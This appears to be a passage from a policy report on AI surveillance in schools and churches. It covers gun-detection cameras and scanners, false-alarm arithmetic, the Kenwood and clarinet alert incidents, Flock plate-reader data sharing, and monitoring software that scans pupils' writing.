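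The Georgia bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors or hand-held wands, but most of the debate concerned AI systems. Its sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that includes Apalachee High School, where a shooting in September 2024 killed four people. Pupils from the school told a committee that the detectors installed since the shooting made them feel safe. Efstration argued that the state secures its courthouses even though a visitor might find another way in, and that schools deserve the same protection. The AI systems do find guns, as in Nashville, where police arrested a 17-year-old in March after a detector picked out a loaded handgun in his backpack.

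Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, pointed to the cost of running them. States may pay for the equipment at first, he said, but not for the software contracts, repairs and staff that follow. Georgia lawmakers replied that districts could use existing school safety grants. Gretchen Walton, an assistant superintendent in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed that money to school police.

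If each of Cobb County's 109 schools opened two entrances for an hour every morning and put two people at each, the work would take 78,480 hours over a 180-day school year, by a rough estimate, or about 44 full-time employees. Smaller schools would need fewer people, and some existing staff could take a turn, but that would leave them less time for other work. One school employee told EdWeek, a newspaper for American educators, that door and video monitoring currently falls to administrative assistants who have no training for a real threat.

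A mandate also means that schools can't decide against the tool, though the Georgia bill, which covers metal detectors and wands, would leave them some choice. In return, a state that required a product could take on the testing that a consortium of districts might otherwise share. If the state only ordered schools to have detectors, the schools would still have to run and check the equipment.

### Shared networks

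Access to Flock Safety's license plate readers can grow separately from sales. If a homeowners' association buys two and its board lets the city police search them, the police gain access to two cameras that they did not buy and that no city council approved.

Police forces also share data with one another. In Texas, more than 200 local agencies have data-sharing agreements with the state police, the Department of Public Safety, that provide wide access to vehicle information (Shaw, 2026, *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas*). The terms of each arrangement determine whether records from a neighbourhood's cameras are shared along with the city's own. The association's volunteers would have to read all of these terms to know what they had agreed to, and the police can sign a new agreement later.

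Removing the cameras is also harder than it looks. In *Flock cameras face growing backlash across Texas counties* (Simpson, 2026), officials said they understood residents' anger but that many of the contracts fell outside their jurisdiction. The cameras look the same from the road, but a resident may have to persuade a county, a city and a private association separately to get them removed.

Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the system. A police officer in Temple, Texas, resigned in August 2026 after an internal audit found that the officer had misused the department's Flock cameras (Williams, 2026, *Temple neighbors push back on Flock cameras after officer resigns*). A television investigation near Houston began with allegations about the police in Pasadena, a neighbouring city (Balogun and Hill, 2026, *Flock cameras across Houston*). Mehta cites news reports that police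 used the network to track a Texas woman who had had an abortion, and that an officer used it to stalk a former partner.

*Flock Safety CEO addresses backlash over misuse concerns* (Terry, 2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, answered such criticism by citing the company's safeguards. The Temple case is evidence both for and against this defence. The police department could audit the searches because they had been recorded, but the audit came after the searches and depended on the department's decision to look.

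A homeowners' association is in a weaker position than the Temple police. Suppose an officer uses the association's two cameras to follow a former partner. The board cannot discipline the officer and may never hear of the search. It can only withdraw access from the whole police force, which would also end the help with stolen cars that probably persuaded residents to pay for the cameras. Flock could do more than any board, for example by automatically sending each private customer a monthly list of outside searches. Shared networks are one area where vendor control has a clear advantage, because only the vendor sees every customer's part of the system.

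### Counting the users

Blad notes that no US federal agency tracks schools' use of AI detection. The most recent federal figures cover daily metal detector checks, which 6.2% of high schools and 4.2% of middle schools reported in 2021–22. All more recent figures come from private surveys and companies that sell the tools.

In an EdWeek survey reported in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026), 25% of respondents said their district or school used AI to monitor cameras for threats or fights, and 21% reported screening systems that find weapons without metal detectors. The most common technology was chemical or acoustic sensors in bathrooms and locker rooms, at 31%.

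The survey had 753 participants, but only the 116 district leaders and 41 principals among them answered this question, so 25% is about 39 people. If those 157 were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be nearly seven percentage points either way. A district leader with 60 schools could also say yes if only one of them had the software, while a principal answered for a single school. The 25% therefore cannot be read as the share of American schools, or of pupils, under AI cameras.

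CoSN's survey of school technology leaders, from about the same months, found 41% using AI with their cameras. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. CoSN asked about any use of AI with cameras, which would include searching old footage for a lost bag, while EdWeek asked about detecting threats and fights. Technology leaders may also know more than principals about what their cameras can do. Between a fifth and two-fifths of districts seem to use AI with their cameras, depending on which uses are counted.

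Vendors' own counts need even more care, because each company chooses what to count.

| Product | Count | Date | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchix | 30 | June 2015 | Churches that had installed it, according to its makers |
| Churchix | More than 200 | December 2019 | Churches the company had worked with "to date" |
| Churchix | More than 200 | August 2025 | Churches, as MIT Technology Review reported |
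| Gloo | More than 140,000 | July 2025 | Churches and individual ministry leaders together |
| Gloo | About 57,000 | July 2025 | Paying customers |
| Coram | More than 1,500 | June 2026 | Locations, so one customer can count several times |

The first Churchix figure comes from Church Times' *Recognition software is able to end churchgoers' anonymity* (2015), and the second from Deseret News. The reported figure rose sharply between 2015 and 2025, but nearly all the increase had happened by 2019. Since then, sales may have stopped, new churches may have replaced others that left, or nobody may have updated the number. Greenshpan would not name his customers to Motherboard, so outsiders cannot check any of the counts.

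The total is small in any case. Greenshpan told Deseret News that about half of his churches were in the United States, or roughly 100. According to Gloo's filing, the country has more than 315,000 Christian congregations, so about one in 3,000 had used Churchix. Other companies also sell face recognition to churches, and surveys would miss churches that hide their cameras, but nothing here suggests that face matching at church doors is common.

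Gloo's count of 140,000 ministry leaders doesn't show how many churches use its spiritual health survey. Several ministry leaders can work at one church, so the count doesn't mean that 44% of the 315,000 American congregations use the company's products. Gloo also has a free tier, and some people may use only its online shop. Renaissance Capital's *Christian tech platform Gloo Holdings prices IPO at $8, below the range* (2025) gives a much lower count of paying customers, but that doesn't show how many churches use the survey either, because a shop customer may never have used it.

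Coram counts locations, so a church with six campuses could add six to the total with a single contract. Coram sells to businesses as well as to schools and churches.

The evidence is better on which churches adopt new software. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,400 leaders of American congregations, about 6,000 of whom answered a question on generative AI. Among congregations with 50 or fewer people at weekend worship, 79% did not use it at all, compared with 24% of those above 250. Size predicted use better than any other factor tested. The survey did not measure monitoring, and writing a newsletter with a chatbot is very different from matching faces. But its results fit the two pastors' comments on ChurchMag and suggest that the churches with the least capacity are, for now, also the least likely to buy monitoring products.

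Buyers seem to stay with a product once they have it. After Evolv settled a Federal Trade Commission case accusing it of misrepresenting how well some of its products worked, the company had to let 65 school districts end their contracts early. Evolv said five did. Some of the other 60 may have been satisfied. Others may have found it hard to tell parents they were removing the scanners, or may have had nothing to replace them with.

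### Who the vendors had in mind

The argument for control at the source starts from the premise that monitoring tools spread to institutions that did not shape them, often from vendors with larger or different customers in mind. Churchix is a good example. Its maker worked for casinos and security organisations, and its watchlist suits a casino better than a church. Entrance scanners are another example, as they are common at concerts and professional sports events, where visitors do not usually carry laptops. Pupils do, and officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell them to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through.

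Gaggle and Flock Safety are exceptions because both started with small customers. Gaggle began in the late 1990s as a provider of email accounts for schools that wanted something safe for children to use, and its scanning of pupils' messages grew out of that service. Flock Safety sold its first cameras to neighbourhoods and won its large police business later. Police forces had plate readers long before Flock, but Flock designed its product for small private customers and brought plate readers to many of them.

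The premise therefore needs to be about influence rather than origin. Schools as a group shaped Gaggle, since it had to sell them something they wanted. A single district with 1,700 pupils has had little more say over the words that set off an alert than a church has over Face-Six's matching software. The district receives a finished product and can accept or refuse it. The narrower premise holds for nearly all the tools here, including those that began in small institutions. Larger buyers can be exceptions, since a denomination negotiating for 1,600 churches, or a state that orders detectors for every school, can ask for changes before it signs.

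A tool's origin still affects how far it can be controlled through its vendor. A company that sells mainly to schools knows how they work and depends on their business, so schools that acted together could push it to publish its error rates or change its defaults. Churches have less leverage over Face-Six, which had a security business before it had church customers. Greenshpan also told Deseret News that his vision was to let anyone with a camera use face recognition. A vendor with that aim is unlikely to restrict its customers unless a law or a court forces it to.

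## Error rates when the event is rare: weapons detection in schools

Vendors sell camera software and entrance scanners as AI weapons detection. The cameras can detect only visible guns, and the scanners can detect only what passes through the entrance. Mistakes by the cameras have very different consequences from mistakes by the scanners.

When a scanner sounds an alarm, a red box on a screen shows where the suspicious object is on the pupil's body or in the bag. Staff take the pupil aside and search the bag by hand or with a wand. This takes at least two staff per lane, and ideally three or four per entrance, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), which covers all 24 of the state's public school systems. A false alarm usually delays the pupil by a minute and causes some embarrassment. An alert from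 a gun-detection camera goes to reviewers, and if they believe the picture shows a gun, an armed police officer may be the next person to reach the pupil.

Maryland's school systems paid an average of about $100,000 per AI scanner. Ordinary walk-through detectors cost about $17,500, and their software is also meant to distinguish weapons from phones and metal water bottles. Camera software costs $100 to $300 per camera a year. Whether an AI scanner or a walk-through detector finds weapons, especially small knives, depends on how sensitive the school makes it.

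### The arithmetic of a rare event

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, follows from its false alarm rate, its miss rate and the base rate, which is how common weapons are among everything scanned. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a school with 1,000 pupils puts a scanner at its only entrance. Over 180 school days, pupils walk through it 180,000 times, and on one of those occasions a pupil has a gun. The scanner catches 90% of guns, so on average it finds 0.9 of a gun a year. The number of false alarms depends on the false alarm rate:

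| False alarm rate | False alarms in a year | How often | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,600 | 20 every morning | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 5 every morning | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 18 | One every two weeks | About 1 in 21 |

Even a scanner that wrongly stops only one harmless pupil in 10,000 raises about 20 false alarms for every gun it finds. The table also makes the lower false-alarm rates look better than they are, because it keeps the miss rate at 10%. A school that lowered its false-alarm rate by turning down the scanner's sensitivity would miss more guns.

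A vendor could truthfully call the scanner in the first row 98% accurate, since it classifies 98% of entries correctly. A scanner that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9994% of the time, because its only error all year would be missing the one gun. A single accuracy figure is therefore almost useless when the target is rare, and a buyer needs the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

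Catching every gun instead of 90% of them would improve precision only from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 3,600. The base rate matters far more. In a school where pupils brought in 20 guns a year, a scanner with the same 2% false alarm rate would find a real gun in about 1 in 200 alarms. A district that tests a scanner in its most violent school should expect lower precision in its other schools.

Deterrence also lowers precision. Seven Maryland school systems told the state's researchers that weapons detection had made their schools safer, citing a "huge deterrent effect" among other things. If pupils leave their guns at home because of the scanner, fewer guns reach it, so a smaller share of its alarms are correct even though it is deterring pupils as the school intended.

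In practice, false alarms fall unevenly across pupils. The same laptop in the same bag can set off the scanner every morning. Blad lists spiral-bound notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles as common causes. This helps schools, which can change how pupils carry a few types of object.

The false alarm rate of camera software is harder to interpret because it may be a share of the frames examined or of the people entering the building. Software that examines one frame a second from each of forty cameras for eight hours processes about 1.15 million frames a day. A false alarm rate of 0.01% per frame would mean 115 false alarms a day, while 0.01% per person would mean one every two weeks at a school where 1,000 people enter each day. Vendors can reduce false alarms by requiring the object to appear in several consecutive frames, but a buyer who hears "99.99%" should still ask what the vendor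 counted.

### What one school can measure

A school can measure a scanner's false alarm rate in a week. If pupils make 5,000 entries and 100 alarms turn out to be laptops and umbrellas, the rate is 2%. Staff also notice quickly when the rate is too high. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train CurvePoint's detector, which uses Wi-Fi signals, but switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

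Misses are much harder to count. Suppose a school has found five real weapons, all of them at the scanner. Even if those were the only five that came in, the miss rate could be as high as about 45%, as with the five replica pistols in the camera test. At one gun a year, the school would need 59 years without a miss to show that the rate is below 5%. It also can't know that only five came in, because its log would look the same if another five had passed through undetected.

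False alarms probably push schools towards settings that miss more weapons. Staff have to deal with each one, and Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that schools can reduce the number by turning down the sensitivity, at the risk of missing guns and knives. A school that does this will notice the shorter queue the next morning, but not any weapons that get through.

Someone who pools results from many schools can do better. Evolv told Undark that its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. That is 153 million entries in a school year and, at the invented base rate of one gun in 180,000 entries, about 850 guns. Alarms would reveal only the guns the scanners caught, so the missed ones would have to be found another way. Searching one pupil in a hundred by hand after the scanner would take about 1.5 million searches a year and, at a miss rate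 of 10%, would find about one missed gun.

There are two cheaper ways to estimate how often scanners miss weapons. Testers can carry disabled guns through scanners in hundreds of schools, and schools can report every weapon that staff find later in the day, through a tip or after a fight. If the scanners missed 30 of 300 test guns, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 7% to 14%. A single school could not run a test of that size, but a vendor, a state or a large consortium could.

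As of February 2026, Undark had found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial AI weapons detection works in schools or anywhere else. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. A Brazilian team went through about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapons and found 13 on computer vision in schools and other public places.

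Ordinary metal detectors have been studied for longer than AI scanners. The Maryland researchers cite a review of 15 years of American studies, which found some reports of fewer pupils bringing weapons but no consistent fall in threats, fights or victimisation. AI scanners might do better because they let pupils through faster, which makes daily screening more practical. But the researchers found no definitive research showing that any of these systems reduces incidents.

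### Weapons missed and weapons found

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another pupil and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert software did not detect the gun. Omnilert told Undark that the school had cameras at the location, but that the gun never came into view of one running the software. The company has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where they can.

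Following that advice would cost schools more, because vendors charge by the camera. Maryland's school systems typically buy detection for only some of a school's cameras, so the gap at Antioch was probably common. In May 2026 an injured pupil sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

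Omnilert could reasonably leave Antioch out of its miss rate because the software never received a picture of the gun, but the school still had a pupil with a gun that the system did not find. A miss rate measured on visible guns in front of working cameras is a poor guide to how often the software will find a gun that a pupil keeps hidden until he uses it. Even if the software had detected the gun, there would have been little time to respond. Undark reports that camera software is supposed to get from image to police dispatch in under five seconds, which would have left about twelve seconds at Antioch.

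Scanners have missed weapons too. In 2022 a pupil in Utica, New York, took a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and, according to police, later attacked a classmate with it. The victim sued the city, the school district, Evolv and a contractor, and the Federal Trade Commission cited the case in its complaint about Evolv's advertising. The district replaced the high school's scanners with ordinary metal detectors. These may catch more knives, but they also react to keys and coins, so the district in effect accepted more false alarms.

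Human mistakes raise the miss rate of any machine. A laboratory test of the metal detectors at one Dallas high school would not have predicted either of two shootings there. In April 2024 a pupil walked through the detectors with a gun and later shot a classmate in the thigh, and the school police blamed human error. A year later, a pupil let a classmate in through a locked side door, and the classmate shot and wounded four people.

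Nashville put AI detection in schools across the district after the Antioch shooting, and it had found at least six guns by March 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* The article presents this as evidence that a system similar to Antioch's works when schools position it well. But the gun that led to an arrest that month was in a backpack, where a camera could not have seen it. At least some of the six finds are evidence for scanners and do little to support the camera software that failed at Antioch.

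ZeroEyes has the largest published count of weapon detections. The company told reporters that its software had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). In a statement to Undark, it described them as "fake and real guns". A replica is worth knowing about, and a reviewer may be unable to tell it from a pistol in a video still. But the total doesn't show how many real guns the company has found, or how many schools it monitored to find them.

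### Alerts in Baltimore County

The most detailed figures on camera alerts come from Baltimore County, where Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after the mistaken alert over a bag of crisps. With 165 schools and its own safety department, the district is large by this report's standards. Its three-year contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million, and the software runs on about 9,500 cameras.

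Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, according to Matthews's account of the investigation. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that they passed on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 flagged objects, the reviewers passed on about 400, and fewer than four required a call to the police. That is fewer than one in 2,500, which is not far from the rate for the invented scanner with a 2% false alarm rate.

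Lawyers for the four pupils allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was narrower, since some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. However, a real gun in a pupil's hand would have required a call to the police, so less than 1% of the alerts showed a pupil holding a real gun.

A system can have very low precision and still send few alerts. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If the total was 5,000, each camera produced one every three or four years, and each school got about 15 a year. A principal who saw all 15 would wait more than six years, on average, for one that required the police, and few people stay practised at a decision that comes up so rarely.

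A principal made the decisive mistake at Kenwood High School. At 7:04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, the software flagged an object in the hand of Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a lift home after football practice. According to the complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's reviewers let the alert through. By 7:06 two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had looked at the pictures and cancelled the alert.

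At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer about the alert. She had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged it. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. Because it was after school hours, the officer passed the report to the local precinct. The police who arrived at 7:23 were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools.

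By then, the account being passed along no longer mentioned that a machine had raised the alarm or that three trained people had rejected it. Simpson, citing the complaint, reports that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen and his three friends to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

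The software's 90% was a score, like the 0.83 for the hypothetical umbrella. If nine in ten pictures with that score had shown guns, the district would have found hundreds of guns, unless scores that high were very rare.

The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias because it assesses objects without considering a person's race or gender. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, disagreed and asked whether the principal would have reported the four boys, who are all Black, if they had been white. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about dark hands in poor light, so the inspector general's reason does not rule out bias. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test for it, but no test of the software would show whether race affected the principal's decision.

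The investigation also found weaknesses in training. District staff said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody produced attendance records, so investigators could not verify this. Staff held a safety update meeting on November 5. Two days later, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, in the same district, while staff moved pupils to a supervised area. The police found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

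Omnilert quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as telling a radio station that "this system works 100% of the time". That figure cannot be a detection rate, because an investigation of alerts cannot count the guns that the system missed.

### The clarinet and what counts as an error

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes sent police an alert about a man in camouflage in a corridor of Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms without finding the man. Dispatchers then looked at the picture again and told the officer the suspected rifle might be a band instrument. He found a pupil with a clarinet among the children hiding in the band room. The boy was dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

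Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said of the alert, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them. The police report gives him some support, since it describes the boy as holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). A reviewer with seconds to judge a picture of someone in camouflage, apparently aiming something long at a door, had more reason for alarm than one looking at a boy on a bench with a packet in his hand.

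Alaimo's defence is about whether the reviewer acted reasonably, whereas the false alarm rate measures how often the system raises an alarm when there is no gun. On that measure, the clarinet is a false alarm however convincing it looked. A vendor that leaves out its reasonable mistakes will therefore report a lower rate than one that counts them all. Officials in Baltimore County likewise said that Omnilert had worked as intended, because it had sent a possible threat to human reviewers.

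Replica guns also make error rates hard to compare. Igbonoba's examples of false alarms include VOLT AI alerts in the Robinson, Texas, school district for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. ZeroEyes, however, counts fake guns among its detections. A buyer comparing two vendors' figures therefore needs to know how each one counts replicas and ordinary objects, such as clarinets, that are mistaken for guns.

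The district that includes Lawton Chiles pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription, according to TechSpot. Officials called the system an effective deterrent but would not disclose whether it had ever stopped a real threat. Parents cannot judge that claim without knowing the number of alerts, real guns and false alarms. The principal wrote to parents, asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The pupil told police he had not realized how he was holding the clarinet.

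### One gun against many alarms

Defenders of these systems rarely dispute that false alarms outnumber guns. They argue that finding one gun is worth many bag searches. This argument is strong for scanners. If each of the 3,600 false alarms in the hypothetical school takes a minute to clear, clearing them all takes 60 hours a year, and the people who do it are already at the door.

The fixed cost of the scanners is larger than the cost of the alarms. Suppose the school buys two AI scanners at Maryland's average price, keeps them for five years and has three staff at the door for an hour each morning. One Maryland school system put the cost of a full-time employee at $82,000, and another paid $10,000 to $25,000 a year for licences and maintenance. At those rates the total would be roughly $80,000 a year, or about $90,000 for each gun found if the school sees one gun a year. If it sees one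 in ten years, each gun found would cost about $900,000. Some parents would think that cheap, while others would rather spend the money on a full-time counsellor. Without evidence on how many shootings either would prevent, neither group can show that the other is wrong.

Maryland's school systems named staffing as the most significant operating cost, and 15 of the 24 used nothing beyond hand-held wands. Some worried that teachers and administrators would be reluctant to search pupils, and that staff who did this in addition to their regular jobs would be less careful. Vendors trained operators for between an hour and a day.

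Supporters of camera-based detection point out that almost nobody watches the cameras. David Wrzesinski, the safety director in Robinson, told Igbonoba that a person paid $30,000 a year to watch a screen could never match the software's consistency. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, compared the false alerts to false fire alarms, which do not necessarily mean that the system has failed. Both points are fair, but a gun alert can send armed officers towards one child, while a fire alarm sends everyone outside.

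The disagreement depends on how much harm a fast police response to a real gun prevents, compared with the harm an armed response to an innocent pupil causes. As a rough illustration, suppose the first is, on average, 200 times the second. Sending the police is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real gun is above about 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so a district could be right to send officers to alerts that are wrong 99% of the time. Alaimo seems to reason this way when he says that school and police officials want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

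However, the assumption of 200 to 1 is hard to defend. The worst outcome of a false alert is that an officer shoots a child, which is the kind of harm the system exists to prevent. The officer at Kenwood who thanked the boys for not running evidently knew how close they had come to being shot. A fast response also helps less than it seems to if a pupil draws the gun only seconds before firing, as at Antioch. It helps more if somebody walks across a car park with a rifle, which is the best case for camera software.

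Even someone who accepts the ratio should want a second look at the image before police are sent. At Kenwood, three people needed no more than two minutes to reject the alert. A two-minute delay would be terrible in a real shooting, but people would also call the police once they heard shots. The delay does the most harm when the gun is real and the pupil has not yet fired, and a district could shorten it by having a trained reviewer on duty whenever its buildings are open.

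Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who believes seconds are critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains school staff, warned of alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously after too many false ones. Both may be true of the same system, because a vendor's reviewer fears missing a gun, while a principal who has received 30 useless alerts may ignore the next. No incident described here involved staff ignoring a correct alert, so for now alarm fatigue is a reasonable prediction about these systems, not an established problem.

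A security official in a district that borders Baltimore County and uses the same system told investigators that the system had produced no false alarm there as severe as the one at Kenwood. SecurityInfoWatch reports that he credited sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. The practice is sensible, but the district's record is weak evidence for it. Baltimore County had two police responses to false alerts in one autumn, out of thousands of alerts over two years. A neighbour with a few hundred alerts could easily have had none by luck, and a sample that small proves little, as with the five guns caught out of five.

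*Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four pupils, recommends more specific changes. School officials would have to look at the picture and confirm that it shows a firearm before calling the police. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would learn that the call began with an automated alert. Any of the last three might have stopped or calmed the response at Kenwood. They would cost far less than a scanner and need no improvement in the software, but a school cannot make them alone because the dispatch system belongs to the police.

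## Alerts that need judgement: scanning pupils' writing

An officer who answers a gun alert can usually find out within minutes whether the object is a gun. Software that scans pupils' emails, essays and searches looks for signs of what a child feels or intends, which a physical search can't confirm. The best-known vendors in American schools include Gaggle, Lightspeed Systems, Securly and GoGuardian, which sells a scanner named Beacon. Gaggle alone covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

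### From a sentence to a phone call

Gaggle connects to a district's Google or Microsoft accounts, so it scans what a pupil writes while logged in, even on a parent's computer. GoGuardian's Beacon runs on school devices and, according to the company, analyses searches, social media, email and AI chat sites, among other things. GoGuardian (2025) began scanning AI chat sites before the 2025–26 school year because pupils had started to tell chatbots about their distress.

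Pupils can avoid most of this monitoring by using a private computer and a private account. O'Daffer and colleagues, the San Diego researchers who studied 14 vendors, think poorer pupils probably face heavier monitoring because the school's computer may be the only one they have. Of the vendors, 86% monitored pupils around the clock, 43% had human reviewers and 71% said they used AI to flag activity. The other 29% flagged it automatically without explaining how. The researchers read the vendors' websites between February and June 2024, so some details may have changed.

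Gaggle picks out worrying text with an AI filter and a list of words about self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). A word list alone would flag "kill" in an essay on the Somme as readily as in a threat, while a trained model can take the surrounding words into account. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) describes how Bark, a vendor that gives schools a free scanner, built such a model. Reviewers labelled millions of posts, and a neural network learned from their labels to sort new text into categories such as depression, cyberbullying and drugs. Viewing a page about self-harm sets off a mild alert, and writing about a recent or imminent suicide attempt sets off a severe one.

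Bark's classification accuracy is above 95% for severe alerts. That figure probably measures how often the software agrees with people who read the same text, and those readers can be wrong about the child.

Gaggle's reviewers see a screenshot and sort it into one of three levels. Only the most serious, "possible student situations", leads to an immediate phone call. Cai cites critics who say Gaggle expects low-paid contractors to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has twelve seconds for each. GoGuardian (2021) offered round-the-clock human review of its "active planning" alerts as an option, so a district without it would have had to judge those alerts itself, including those that came at night.

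Ten of the 14 vendors send after-hours alerts to staff the school has named in advance, such as a counsellor or principal. Gaggle contacts the police only when it cannot reach the school, but districts with Beacon often rely on local officers to check on pupils at night, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The first adult to arrive may then be an officer who has never met the child.

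### What counts as an error

A pupil who types "I don't want to be here tomorrow" could be writing dialogue for a short story, complaining about a maths test or in real danger. The context needed to tell which may be on another page or not written down at all.

Scanning software has flagged harmless writing. Bryn Foster, a pupil at an arts school in Vancouver, Washington, had to see the principal because her short story contained a mildly violent scene. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged Natasha Torkzaban for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, reports that records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation show alerts for pages containing the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring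 Software* warns that the software may confuse research on Sylvia Plath, a poet who died by suicide, with a search by a pupil at risk.

These cases are easy because the context makes the meaning clear. In harder ones, a staff member talks to the pupil and decides whether the alert was serious. A pupil in danger may insist that the message was a joke, and one who was joking may seem evasive because the conversation is frightening. The school then records the staff member's opinion as the outcome. To measure the scanner's errors, a clinician would have to assess samples of both flagged and unflagged pupils.

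In the largest study of these alerts, Sumner and colleagues, from Bark and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared 227 pupils who had severe self-harm alerts with 1,135 similar pupils at the same schools. Pupils with earlier alerts in five or more other categories had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert of pupils with none. Bark's software produced both the earlier alerts and the severe ones. Reviewers confirmed each severe alert by reading the text, but no clinician saw the children. The study shows that pupils who write several kinds of worrying thing are much more likely to write the most worrying kind, which could help a counsellor decide whom to see first. It does not show how often a pupil with a severe alert is actually at risk of self-harm.

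The base rate also depends on what the alert is meant to detect. In a 2019 survey that Sumner and colleagues cite, 18.8% of American high school pupils said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. A counsellor who called in pupils at random would find one with that history about one time in five. This may partly explain why school staff find even poor alerts useful. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert is a chance to meet a pupil she may not know. Deaths by suicide are thousands of times rarer than suicidal thoughts, so if an alert is taken as a prediction that a child will die without help, nearly all alerts are wrong.

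### What districts have counted

Few districts publish figures, and those that exist count different things.

| District | Vendor | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Gaggle | More than 1,200 alerts | Ten months |
| Vancouver, Washington | Gaggle | Nearly 2,200 pupils with an alert | One year |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Gaggle | Nearly 1,000 alerts | One school year |
| Polk County, Florida | Gaggle | Nearly 500 alerts to the school safety programme | Four years |
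| New Franklin, Missouri | Bark | Hundreds of thousands of alerts | Since 2022 |

The Lawrence figures, which the Associated Press obtained through a records request, are the most informative about errors. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. About 80 alerts a month therefore needed no action. About a third of all alerts did need action, which is far better than the precision of gun alerts in Baltimore County. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a gun alert is right only if there is a gun, while a writing alert counts as right if an official thinks it deserved attention.

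In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and removed them from the pupils' online storage. Only pupils who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

In Vancouver, the 2,200 pupils were about 10% of enrolment. At Foster's school the share was about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction and poetry. If a random tenth of pupils set off an alert every year, about half would do so at least once during seven years of secondary school (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). The true share is probably lower, since some pupils will set off alerts year after year.

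Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so its safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 pupils. That is far below Vancouver's rate, so the programme probably saw only the most serious cases. The alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. These took place under Florida's Baker Act, which allows the authorities to hold people for assessment if they pose a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic. Some of the children examined may have been in real danger. The district could find out how many by asking what the examining doctors concluded, and that figure would be more useful than the number of alerts.

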